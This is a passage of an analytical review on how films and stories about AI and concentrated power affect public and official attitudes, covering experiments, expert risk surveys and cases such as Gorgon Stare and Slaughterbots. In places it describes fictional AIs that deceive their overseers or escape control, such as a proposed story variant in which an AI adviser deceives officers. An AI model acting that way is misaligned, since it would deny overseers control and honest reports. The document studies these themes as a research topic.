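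The Japanese series *Psycho-Pass* puts the brains inside Japan's own government, but a century in the future. José Padilha talked about police killings in Rio de Janeiro when he discussed *RoboCop*, but he set the film in Tehran and America. Those settings suited an American studio film and moved the subject away from the police he knew best.

Censorship probably matters more where the state is strongest. Chinese cinemas can show only films the authorities have approved, so a Chinese director is unlikely to be able to release a thriller about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the police system that gathers data on Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Sania and colleagues report that the platform has recommended detentions using simple rules and vague signs such as a person's emotions, which would make a frightening plot. Foreign studios that hope to sell tickets in China also have a reason to avoid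 making the Chinese state the villain.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Neither *Untold AI* nor Peiro and colleagues' study of film synopses sorts the AI's owners by country. The availability of source material may also matter more than censorship. British and American writers can draw on court cases, leaks, public inquiries and former officials who will talk. Sania and colleagues found less information about oversight and safeguards for the Chinese, Russian and Israeli military systems than for the others, so a screenwriter setting a realistic story in Xinjiang or Moscow would have to invent more.

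## What experiments and surveys show about viewers' attitudes

The worry that thrillers make viewers overlook an open seizure of power assumes that people learn how power is seized from thrillers. The claim that stories shape public views of AI and power has four parts, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

- People often see such stories.
- The stories change people's attitudes.
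- The change concerns who controls AI, as well as what machines might do by themselves.
- The change lasts.

Researchers have mostly tested whether stories change attitudes, and have found modest effects. Few studies have tested whether viewers think about who controls AI after watching.

### How many people see these stories

Christopher Noessel's list for *Untold AI* contains many films about obedient machines controlled by bad people, but it does not show how many people watched them. Surveys often measure only how much science fiction people watch, which groups *Person of Interest* with films about space travel.

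The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and franchises, several with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. They reported in Good Authority, where political scientists write about their research, that the most devoted science fiction viewers were a small part of the population. The survey doesn't show how many people have seen a story about AI that serves a few people. A viewer may also remember *The Winter Soldier* as a superhero film and forget that its plot depends on a targeting algorithm.

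Press interest in dark futures has grown. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris, writing for Good Authority, searched a large news archive and found five mentions of "dystopia" or "dystopian" in 1985 and 25,078 about three decades later. These figures only count journalists' use of the words, and the archive has probably grown too. Most people have probably seen a rogue AI on screen, but nobody seems to have measured how many have seen a story about an AI-enabled power grab.

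### Fiction about cruel rulers

Jones and Paris (2018) came closest to testing fiction in which a small group rules everyone else. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, they report three experiments with the *Hunger Games* series, in which a powerful elite oppresses the poor and a young heroine rebels.

The first experiment involved 272 adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online work. One group read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film. A second group did the same with *Divergent*, a similar series, and a third read and watched nothing. Everyone then used a slider to rate how justifiable several actions against an unjust government were, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable"). The other two experiments used university students, about 700 in all.

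The table gives average answers from the three experiments combined, for the 550 people who either saw *The Hunger Games* or saw nothing.

| Action | Saw nothing | Saw *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Cyber-attacks | 30 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

*The Hunger Games* made people somewhat more willing to accept violence, though the average viewer still thought it mostly unjustified. For armed rebellion, the published standard errors imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

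Jones and Paris then tried to rule out other explanations. In the second experiment, one group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no tyrants, and showed no significant increase in support for political violence. In the third, one group read and watched news coverage of the anti-government protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, including tear gas, water cannon and bloody injuries. This also had little effect. Jones and Paris concluded that a dystopian story can move people more than real events with similar themes.

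The third experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than the others. Its *Hunger Games* group gave armed rebellion an average rating of 29, against 23 for the news group and 24 for people who saw nothing. The five-point gap between the *Hunger Games* group and those who saw nothing was not statistically significant. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. The fiction and news groups also differed in their party loyalties, the one clear imbalance in the random assignment.

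Another weakness is that Jones and Paris left out anyone who skipped any of the questions about justified actions, which reduced the *Hunger Games* and no-media groups from 651 people to 550. If the film made some kinds of people more likely to skip a question, the remaining groups were no longer quite comparable. Almost no one was excluded from the first experiment, where the effect was clear, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole result.

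Viewers of *The Hunger Games* trusted politicians no less than other participants did, and were no more likely to say that they would sign a petition, contact a representative in Congress or volunteer. On this evidence, a story about a ruling clique makes rebellion seem a little more acceptable but does not make people more willing to do ordinary political work, which the remedies for an AI-enabled power grab depend on. Jones and Paris thought it highly unlikely that such fiction alone would send anyone into the street to break things.

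### Killer robots and pictures of Skynet

In a survey published in 2018, Carpenter and Young studied opinion on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting films to frighten people. Carpenter and Young found that the name made no significant difference to opinion.

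Half the sample answered the questions about films before the questions about weapons, and the other half did the reverse, to test whether thinking about films first would change people's views on weapons (an effect called priming). Across the whole sample, the order made no significant difference. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first, but only among the most devoted viewers.

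Carpenter and Young did not randomly assign people to be fans, so something other than being a fan may explain fans' greater opposition. They did randomize the question order, so reminding fans of films probably strengthened their opposition. But this second finding concerns one subgroup, and researchers who examine several subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one by chance.

Priming experiments can also miss the influence of films people saw years ago, since a reminder only brings back ideas a person already has. If films had already taught everyone to fear armed robots, asking about *The Terminator* first would change little. Carpenter and Young had another reason to doubt that films explain this fear. When they asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons for not leaving decisions to kill to machines.

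*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment that showed people film villains. The researchers used a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. They gave everyone a definition of AI, then varied the accompanying text and pictures.

- The text said that AI could solve many of the world's problems, or that it could "spell the end of humanity", or both, or neither.
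- The pictures showed the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, two friendly-looking personal robots, or Skynet, a Terminator and Ultron, a villain from the *Avengers* films. One group saw no pictures.

Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongest opposition) to 4 (strongest support). People who read the hopeful text averaged 2.59, and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41 (d = 0.17). Neither group differed significantly from people who read no argument, who averaged 2.50. The pictures had no significant effect on their own.

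Text and pictures together had a small effect. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful text, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the frightening one. This gap of about half a point overstates the effect because it compares the highest and lowest of sixteen groups. With about 120 people in each group, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by almost 0.3 even if neither text nor pictures had any effect.

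Unlike a story, a picture of Ultron has no character to care about and no sequence of events, and it took a moment to look at. Bingaman and colleagues acknowledged that their materials were brief and that repeated exposure might have a stronger effect.

Longer reading does change views, at least immediately. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people in the United States about AI before and after they read several articles. The 97 participants who read warnings of catastrophe changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms, as thinking and deciding. The human-like wording made little or no difference. Films humanize AI much more than wording does, since they give it a voice and sometimes a face, but the finding does count against the idea that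 careless vocabulary leads people to imagine scheming machines.

### Why fans' opinions cannot settle the question

In 2022 Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI, and Nader and colleagues also reported a link between watching science fiction and attitudes to AI. The fans Carpenter and Young studied, however, were more opposed than other people to one use of AI. These findings could be consistent if fans like technology in general but dislike armed robots.

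None of this shows that films cause the opinions. People who already like technology may choose science fiction, or a third factor may affect both viewing and opinion. In an invented example, half of a group is enthusiastic about science and watches more science fiction than the other half. Seventy per cent of the enthusiasts and 40 per cent of the others favour AI, whatever they watch. People who watch more science fiction would then be more likely to favour AI, even though watching it had no effect on their opinions.

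| | Watch a lot of science fiction | Watch little |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who favour AI | 210 of 300 | 140 of 200 |
| Others who favour AI | 40 of 100 | 160 of 400 |
| Everyone who favours AI | 250 of 400 (62.5%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |

In this example, frequent viewers favour AI by 12.5 points more even though films have no influence. Comparing viewers who are equally enthusiastic about science would remove the gap, but a researcher who had not measured that enthusiasm could not tell whether films had caused it.

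Enthusiasm for science could plausibly explain the link that Brewer and colleagues found. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. The paper is a preprint and did not examine films. If optimists also watch more science fiction, which is likely but unproven, the link could arise without any film changing anyone's mind.

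The bias could also work the other way. Frightening films might reduce support for AI among its keenest supporters, yet a survey would still find those viewers more favourable than everyone else. Only an experiment in which researchers assign what people watch can separate the films' effect from viewers' existing attitudes.

### Who controls the AI

None of these experiments measured whether people worried more about AI or about its owners. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI in general, which does not distinguish between the two worries. After a film like *RoboCop*, one viewer might oppose AI because robots malfunction and another because companies will use them to escape the law, but their scores would be the same. A third might support more research and want much stricter control of whoever owns the results, and the film would seem to have had no effect on him. Flanders and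 Nungsari's data have a similar limit, since the question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

Jones and Paris measured attitudes towards rulers, but they did not address AI, and their questions assumed the government was unjust. Their results show how people would respond to a government they knew was unjust, not whether fiction makes them quicker to suspect a government of injustice.

Hou and colleagues asked the most relevant question. They described cases in which an AI caused harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and had participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility. If a story led people to blame machines, the AI should move up this ranking and the company down. Reading articles that described AI in human terms had little or no effect on the rankings. But those articles explained current technology,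 and nobody has asked the same question of people who have just watched *Colossus* or *The Capture*.

There is therefore almost no direct evidence that stories about AI controlled by a few make audiences think about who controls it. Such an effect remains plausible, because a short extract from *The Hunger Games* changed what people thought was acceptable to do against an unjust government. But the experiments show only that it is plausible, since the rulers in them would have been hateful without AI.

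### Two weeks later

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the reading or viewing, so they don't show whether the effects last long enough to influence an election or a law.

For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 people the whole of *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief and his service robot. Another 27 people saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film about journalists and an inventor who is building a time machine. All the participants were students or other young adults. Afterwards, and again online about two weeks later, they said how clear an idea they had of what service robots could do for elderly people, and whether they would use one.

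People who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of such robots, by a full point on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and by 0.97 points two weeks later. They were not significantly more willing to use one either time. The immediate difference in willingness was 0.16 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the true effect could have been anything from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

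The researchers also reported an indirect route, in which the films affected how clear an idea people had of robots, a clearer idea made people feel closer to robots, and closeness made them more willing to use one. The experiment supports only the first step, because the researchers assigned films at random but could not assign clarity or closeness. Someone may have felt close to robots and wanted to use one because they already liked robots.

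A film can thus leave people with a more definite picture for at least two weeks without clearly changing what they want. This may be the most useful finding for understanding stories about power, because somebody who has seen *The Winter Soldier* may find it easier to imagine a government choosing targets by algorithm, but may also be less alert to a version that looks different from the film.

Jones and Paris's data contain a hint of longer-lasting effects. People who had read or seen *The Hunger Games* before the experiment scored 8 points higher on violent action than those who had not, slightly more than the 7 points the experiment itself added. The earlier exposure may have had a lasting effect, or people who tolerate rebellion may be more likely to enjoy *The Hunger Games*. Age also explains some of the gap, which shrank to 6 points after Jones and Paris allowed for age and sex.

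### Whether rogue machines crowd out human villains

Hibbard complains that Hollywood pits AI against humanity. Such films may teach people to fear a machine that rebels and to overlook the danger of a person whose machine obeys. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 study, made the broader argument that stories about superintelligence distracted people from more pressing issues. One observed that vivid stories make a risk easy to talk about even if it is not the greatest one.

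*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

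The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If fear of catastrophe crowds out other fears, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The table shows the change in those ratings compared with the control group. Because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, they also corrected their results for chance findings.

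| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

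Only the seriousness rating in the second experiment fell, and the larger third experiment did not replicate this. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

This is good evidence that a few headlines about catastrophe do not make people stop caring about other harms. It applies less directly to stories about power, because the present harms in question were those such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not a coup or a ruling party with a loyal robot army. Headlines are also shorter than films. And people who rate each danger on its own scale can rate them all highly. Crowding out would show up more clearly if they had to choose which danger a legislator should deal with first.

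*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that the result counts against a simple distraction effect in individuals but says it doesn't settle whether institutions are distracted. A newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, so attention to rogue machines could displace attention to rulers even if every voter worried about both.

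Warnings of extinction may not be strong enough to displace many other concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for organisations that try to influence public debate on AI, argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action. They suggest this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection with their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. An AI-enabled power grab is less final than extinction and more remote than losing a job, so it may receive little attention whatever films do.

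### Experts who fear both

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey by the research group AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Seventy-three per cent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said this of dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses. Only false information, at 86 per cent, and the manipulation of public opinion, at 79 per cent, ranked higher. The survey did not separate how likely respondents thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be.

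In the same survey, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. If the people answering the two questions were alike, then because 73 and 51 add up to 124, at least 24 per cent would hold both views, or at least 11 per cent with the lower figure. The true overlap could be much larger.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Respondents might also have read "loss of human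 power" differently. Some might have counted a few people ruling everyone else for ever, while others might have left that out because humans would still be in charge.

Other surveys ask experts to choose between dangers, which is a stricter test of crowding out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who each named their three greatest concerns from a list of 24 for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyber-attacks were named by 26.8 per cent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent and dangerous capabilities by 21.6 per cent, though such capabilities could serve either a rogue machine or its owner. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* adds that power centralisation was one of five risks that the panel considered more than 10 per cent likely to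 cause a catastrophe by 2030 even after affordable precautions.

A much smaller poll supports the same conclusion. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Asked to name the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 per cent chose malicious use, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. Another 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects, including the concentration of power in a few companies. Both ranked ahead of AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by nine points.

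These experts have presumably seen *The Terminator* and still rank human misuse very high. But they read about AI for their work, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary audience concludes, and the surveys didn't ask what they watch. The surveys show that people can fear a rogue AI and powerful people at the same time, but not whether films lead the public to replace the second fear with the first.

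### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared the effects of a story about a few people controlling AI with those of a story about a rogue AI, though one may exist, because research on attitudes to AI is extensive and scattered. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. About 31 of the studies (12.4 per cent) used survey experiments.

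*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design, randomly assigning AI experts to read one of four non-fiction texts. Two dealt with the risks of advanced AI, one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, warned mainly about other technologies. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking the malicious use of AI, served as a neutral baseline.

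A proper comparison would need versions of one story that differ only in who is in control. The third series of *The Capture* would work for this because its plot barely depends on the AI adviser, Simon. A few new scenes could give the same killings and cover-ups three different causes.

| Version | Who directs the plot | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Held AI | Officers, who overrule Simon when it suits them | Tests a story of a power grab |
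| Rogue AI | Simon, which deceives the officers | Tests a story of machine rebellion |
| No AI | A secret committee | Shows how much any conspiracy story does |
| Unrelated drama | Nobody | Shows opinions without such a story |

Researchers would assign viewers to a version at random. Afterwards, before mentioning any danger, they would ask viewers what worries them most about AI, so as not to influence their answers. They would then ask them to divide a fixed budget between technical safety tests and outside inspection of whoever runs AI. They could also ask Hou and colleagues' question about responsibility. Finally, to test whether people recognise an open power grab, researchers could have viewers read a dull news report about a president who orders the civil service's AI to follow his instructions, and ask whether anything in it concerned them.

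The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

An experiment with four groups would need about 543 people in each, or 2,172 in total, to reliably detect an effect as small as the d of 0.17 that Bingaman and colleagues found between hopeful and frightening texts. If the effect halved within two weeks, detecting it then would take four times as many people, nearly 8,700, plus replacements for those who did not return. The experiment with *Robot and Frank* had about 28 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects with a d of about 0.75 or more, which is larger than any found in the experiments with headlines or extracts.

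The cost would be manageable. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a task that took 38 minutes on average. At that rate, paying 2,172 people to watch a short episode and answer questions would cost about $36,000, and paying 8,700 would cost about $144,000. Filming the extra scenes would probably be harder, though researchers could start with written stories or animation. They should also repeat the experiment with a different story, as Jones and Paris did with *Divergent*, because the two versions of any one story might differ in how exciting they were as well as in who was in control.

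Viewers of the version in which people control the AI and viewers of the version in which it goes rogue might both ask only for a better off switch. That would mean that giving the AI a human master made no difference to how audiences want AI governed. Viewers of the first version might instead want more inspection of AI's owners than viewers of the second do. The version without AI would then help to explain why. If it had the same effect, viewers would have learned to distrust secret committees and nothing in particular about AI.

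## What officials, engineers and campaigners took from the screen

Experiments need hundreds of viewers because one viewer's opinion makes little difference. A president, the head of an intelligence agency or an engineer at a government laboratory can change a good deal after seeing one film, but nobody can run a controlled trial on them. The evidence is what they or their colleagues said afterwards. Because people enjoy telling stories about films, it is worth checking who told each story, what was already under way when the film came out, and whether the viewer took away the lesson the film taught.

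### A film night at Camp David

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required leading developers to give the government the results of their safety tests, and it told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling AI-generated material. In *Biden signing new AI order*, a report for the Associated Press, Boak and O'Brien (2023) mention that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* during a weekend at Camp David, the presidential retreat, with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

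Reed was there, so he is a good witness, but he said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, and he assumed Biden was already worried. Biden's science advisers had devoted two meetings to AI, and his cabinet had discussed it at two more. In June, a month before the film opened, he had met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI. Technology companies had also made voluntary safety commitments, which the order extended. Reed recalled Biden seeing fake pictures of himself and his dog, and hearing software that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien give the threat of such fakes, not the film, as Biden's reason for making labels a priority.

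Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, an article in *Fortune*, that the film had helped inspire Biden to sign the order. They based this stronger claim on the same sentence from Reed. They also wrote that the order had been months in the making and that it was unclear when Biden saw the film, but their headline presented the Tom Cruise film as a key factor.

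The order addresses only part of the danger in the film. Test results might help officials notice a dangerous AI like the Entity before it escaped. But most of the film's governments want to own the Entity, and none of the measures that Boak and O'Brien describe would stop a government from keeping such an AI for itself. The American Civil Liberties Union came closest to raising a concern about a few people controlling AI when it pressed the White House to make sure AI tools worked for everyone and to hold technology billionaires to account.

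### The NSA and its image

The NSA had hoped that *Enemy of the State* would make it look good, but the finished film showed NSA men murdering a congressman. BuzzFeed News' *NSA Tried PR Effort With Film "Enemy Of The State"* is based on internal emails that the agency released under the Freedom of Information Act. The director, Tony Scott, and two of his producers visited the agency's headquarters in Maryland, and the staff looked forward to the release.

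Michael Hayden, who became director of the agency in 1999, told CNN in 2001 that it could not survive if the public's impression of it came from "the last Will Smith movie". Time magazine, citing James Risen's 2006 book *State of War*, reports that the portrayal appalled Hayden and that he responded with a public relations campaign.

The new openness also had other causes, and it began before Hayden. Weadon, in *Lifting the Curtain on "No Such Agency"*, a history published by the NSA, traces it to the end of the Cold War, when Congress became less willing to fund intelligence without asking questions. William Studeman, the director at the time, set up a history centre and led the effort to create a museum. Hayden's predecessor, Kenneth Minihan, was the first to let outside cameras into the building. As an official historian, Weadon may be inclined to credit the agency with foresight, but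 Studeman had left years before the film was made.

Hayden also needed money and recruits. His *Address to Kennedy Political Union of American University* (2000) described a software failure that had cut off the NSA's network for 72 hours, asked for steady investment and ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. CNN's *NEWSROOM for April 20, 2001* (2001) ended a series from inside the agency with coverage of a job fair at headquarters, and its presenters did not mention the film.

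Hayden did answer the film in his speech, though. He joked that the NSA had no squad of assassins and did not track cars by satellite, then listed the rules. Agents needed a court warrant to spy on an American inside the country and the Attorney General's approval to spy on one abroad. Two congressional committees scrutinised the agency. Employees who missed the annual training on these rules lost access to the databases. This is a serious reply to a story about an official whom nobody can restrain, and it describes more protection than the film does, where Dean survives through luck and Brill's help.

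In the CNN interview, according to *Time*, Hayden said that abuses were possible but were not happening. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept Americans' international communications without the warrants Hayden had cited. PBS's *The Spy Factory* (2009) described the programme as listening in on millions of Americans. A leak had made the programme public in December 2005. At Hayden's 2006 confirmation hearing for director of the CIA, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee called the leak a grave breach of national security. The programme's defenders said it was aimed at terrorists and that the president had the authority to order it.

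Hayden concluded from *Enemy of the State* that the public misunderstood his agency, and he set out to explain it better. The film's warning was about a powerful official who finds the existing limits inconvenient. Reynolds kills to get a new surveillance law passed, while Bush and the NSA expanded surveillance without a new law. The safeguards Hayden listed did exist at the time, but they depended on presidents choosing to use them.

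Other people at the agency may have envied the film's gadgets. *NO SUCH AGENCY* (Sweeney, 2013) cites a book by Marc Ambinder and D. B. Grady, who report that some NSA managers privately thought "If only!" This is second-hand and the managers are unnamed, but there is a more detailed story about an engineer who had the same reaction.

### A film's satellite as a design idea

One evening in 1998, an employee of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California, took his wife to see *Enemy of the State*. The satellite that follows Dean everywhere thrilled him, and when the film ended he hurried home and left his supervisor a message saying he had a great idea. Arthur Holland Michel, who co-directed a research centre on drones at Bard College, told the story in his book *Eyes in the Sky* and in a talk, Carnegie Council's *Eyes in the Sky* (2019).

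His team had no satellite, so they strapped several digital cameras together and pointed them at the ground from a helicopter. They meant to watch suspected nuclear sites in countries such as Syria, but government agencies showed little interest. That changed after 2003, when roadside bombs became the main threat to American troops in Iraq. The CIA asked JASON, a secretive group of scientists who advise the government, for ideas. John Marion, an engineer from Livermore, explained at one of its meetings how the cameras could help.

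1. An aircraft records a whole city continuously.
2. When a bomb goes off, analysts go back through the recording to see who planted it and where that person came from.
3. They then follow the person forwards from the bombing to wherever he went.
4. They track the other vehicles that called at those addresses, and the places those vehicles visited, until they have mapped the network behind the bomb.

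The CIA backed the idea immediately, and the cameras reached Iraq a couple of years later, then Afghanistan. Holland Michel said that Blue Devil, a fleet of four aircraft, contributed to the killing or capture of 1,200 suspected insurgents in three years. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot check how many of them were insurgents. Engineers then built a larger system, Gorgon Stare, from the kind of tiny cameras found in mobile phones.

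The real system goes further than the film's in one respect, because it records a whole city, including people nobody suspected at the time, while Reynolds's satellite follows one known man.

In 2016 the technology was used in the United States, when an aircraft secretly recorded 32 square miles of Baltimore for the police. John Arnold, a Texan billionaire, paid for it, and because the money was a gift the police did not have to ask the mayor, the city council or the state legislature. In *Person of Interest*, Greer gets Samaritan its first live data by offering a senator a free trial, and Baltimore shows that a free trial can also bypass elected bodies in real life. Holland Michel sat in on a briefing where one detective compared the system to *Enemy of the State*. Public anger ended the programme when it came to light. Holland Michel said in his talk that it had not been illegal, but in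 2021, after the talk, a federal appeals court ruled that a second Baltimore programme, which the police had announced publicly, breached the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

Private individuals can also use cameras to watch people. Another engineer told Holland Michel that he had flown his own plane over the protests that followed the police killing of Michael Brown near St Louis in 2014. He said he was testing tracking software. He also called the protesters thugs and said he would have told the police about anything that concerned him.

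The need for labour limited these systems in 2019. One of Holland Michel's sources said it took a million people to watch a million people, because someone had to click on each moving dot. AI could follow a chosen car, and every car that met it, without anybody clicking. Companies were also working on software to flag suspicious driving, such as sudden U-turns and aimless circling. Holland Michel drove this way himself when he got lost on the way to one of these companies.

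The evidence that a film began all this comes almost entirely from Holland Michel. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *From satellite reconnaissance to WAMI, Gorgon Stare may have started technologies* (2019) repeats the journal *Nature*'s description of the film as "an inspiration, even a blueprint", but this is the same story at second hand. Neither the article nor the talk names the man in the cinema. The New Atlantis' *All Activities Monitored*, a review of the book, reports that one of the team's first consultants had made the film's special effects, which would be easier to confirm. The detective's comparison shows only that the two look alike.

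The film plausibly started the Livermore project, but it probably had little influence after that. The bombs in Iraq created the demand, while phone cameras and the processors in games consoles made bigger versions affordable. Without the film, somebody would probably still have built a city-wide camera, perhaps a few years later.

The engineer did not misunderstand the film when he took its warning as a blueprint. Its satellite always works, and much of the excitement comes from watching it work. A viewer can want the satellite without wanting Reynolds to have it, and watching for nuclear weapons is a respectable use. But a camera's design doesn't specify who may use it, so the part of the film about the satellite's owner did not carry over into the engineer's work. Still, Holland Michel said that the engineers talked to him because they knew the technology was dangerous, and that even its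 keenest supporters wanted some regulation.

### Campaigners who made their own film

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used films more deliberately. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed the campaign's leaders and observed its main events, because scholars often asserted that popular culture affected global policy without checking. This method suits the question better than the survey she later ran with Kevin Young, since a few dozen organisers and diplomats may matter more to a treaty than the average voter. But campaigners may not know, or may not want to admit, how much a film influenced them.

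The order of events suggests that films gave the campaign publicity for an argument it already had. Human Rights Watch published its case against killer robots in 2012. The new *RoboCop*, about a company that removes human judgement from its policeman, came out in February 2014, and Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, posted an article headed "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". That May, as diplomats discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, she wrote another on science fiction becoming reality. A *Wall Street Journal* blog announced "Judgment Day" for killer robots, a phrase from the *Terminator* films about Skynet.

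In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released a short film of their own, *Slaughterbots*. It opens with a product launch, where a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into a dummy's skull. He promises that the drones will kill only the bad people. In the news reports that follow, swarms kill senators from one party, then students who had shared a video about corruption, and nobody can say who sent the drones. Russell appears at the end to say that the film combines technologies that already exist.

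*Slaughterbots* shows AI in the hands of a few as clearly as any feature film, since its drones never disobey. Campaigners screened it in Geneva in November 2017, alongside the first formal meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons. Governments had agreed in 2016 to hold that meeting, so the film did not prompt it, but it reached millions of people online.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's policy for such weapons, criticised the film the next month in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He accepted that someone could build the drone but doubted that governments would mass-produce it to kill civilians. He thought defences as simple as netting would stop much of an attack, and he did not believe terrorists could obtain thousands of the drones. He also thought a frightening film was a poor basis for policy. Russell and three colleagues replied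 in the same magazine. They argued that governments had mass-produced weapons of mass destruction before, that nobody had demonstrated a reliable defence against a large swarm, and that weapons made in great numbers tend to spread.

The two sides differ mainly over whether states would mass-produce the drones. Russia and Ukraine have since made small explosive drones in enormous numbers, which supports the film's makers. However, human pilots steer most of these drones, and the factories supply armies at war. Both countries also hang nets over roads to protect vehicles, which supports Scharre's argument. Neither fact shows what would happen in a city at peace whose residents had no warning.

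The film also fits awkwardly with the talks where campaigners showed it. The diplomats met under a treaty that covers armed conflict, but the killings in *Slaughterbots* look like a way to get rid of political opponents at home. A ban could still help by closing the factories that make the drones. But a ruling party that wanted them for its own police could agree to a ban limited to battlefields and still keep them.

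### Personal ratings and Chinese social credit

Journalists and politicians have used "Nosedive", an episode of the series *Black Mirror* that Netflix released in October 2016, to explain a real country. In the episode, people rate each other out of five after every meeting, and their averages decide where they can live and how others treat them. Lacie has 4.2 and needs 4.5 to get a discount on a flat, so she hopes to win high marks with a speech at a popular old friend's wedding. A quarrel and a cancelled flight start to lower her score, and each loss makes the next more likely. She ends up in a cell, happily trading insults with another prisoner.

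In the "Black Mirror" episode "Nosedive", no government appears to run the ratings that people give one another, and the episode never shows who profits from them. Lacie, the main character, suffers from her neighbours' snobbery and her own. Western news reports often described China's planned social credit system as "Nosedive" come true, with the Communist Party giving each citizen one score. But the Chinese government had published its plan in June 2014, more than two years before the episode.

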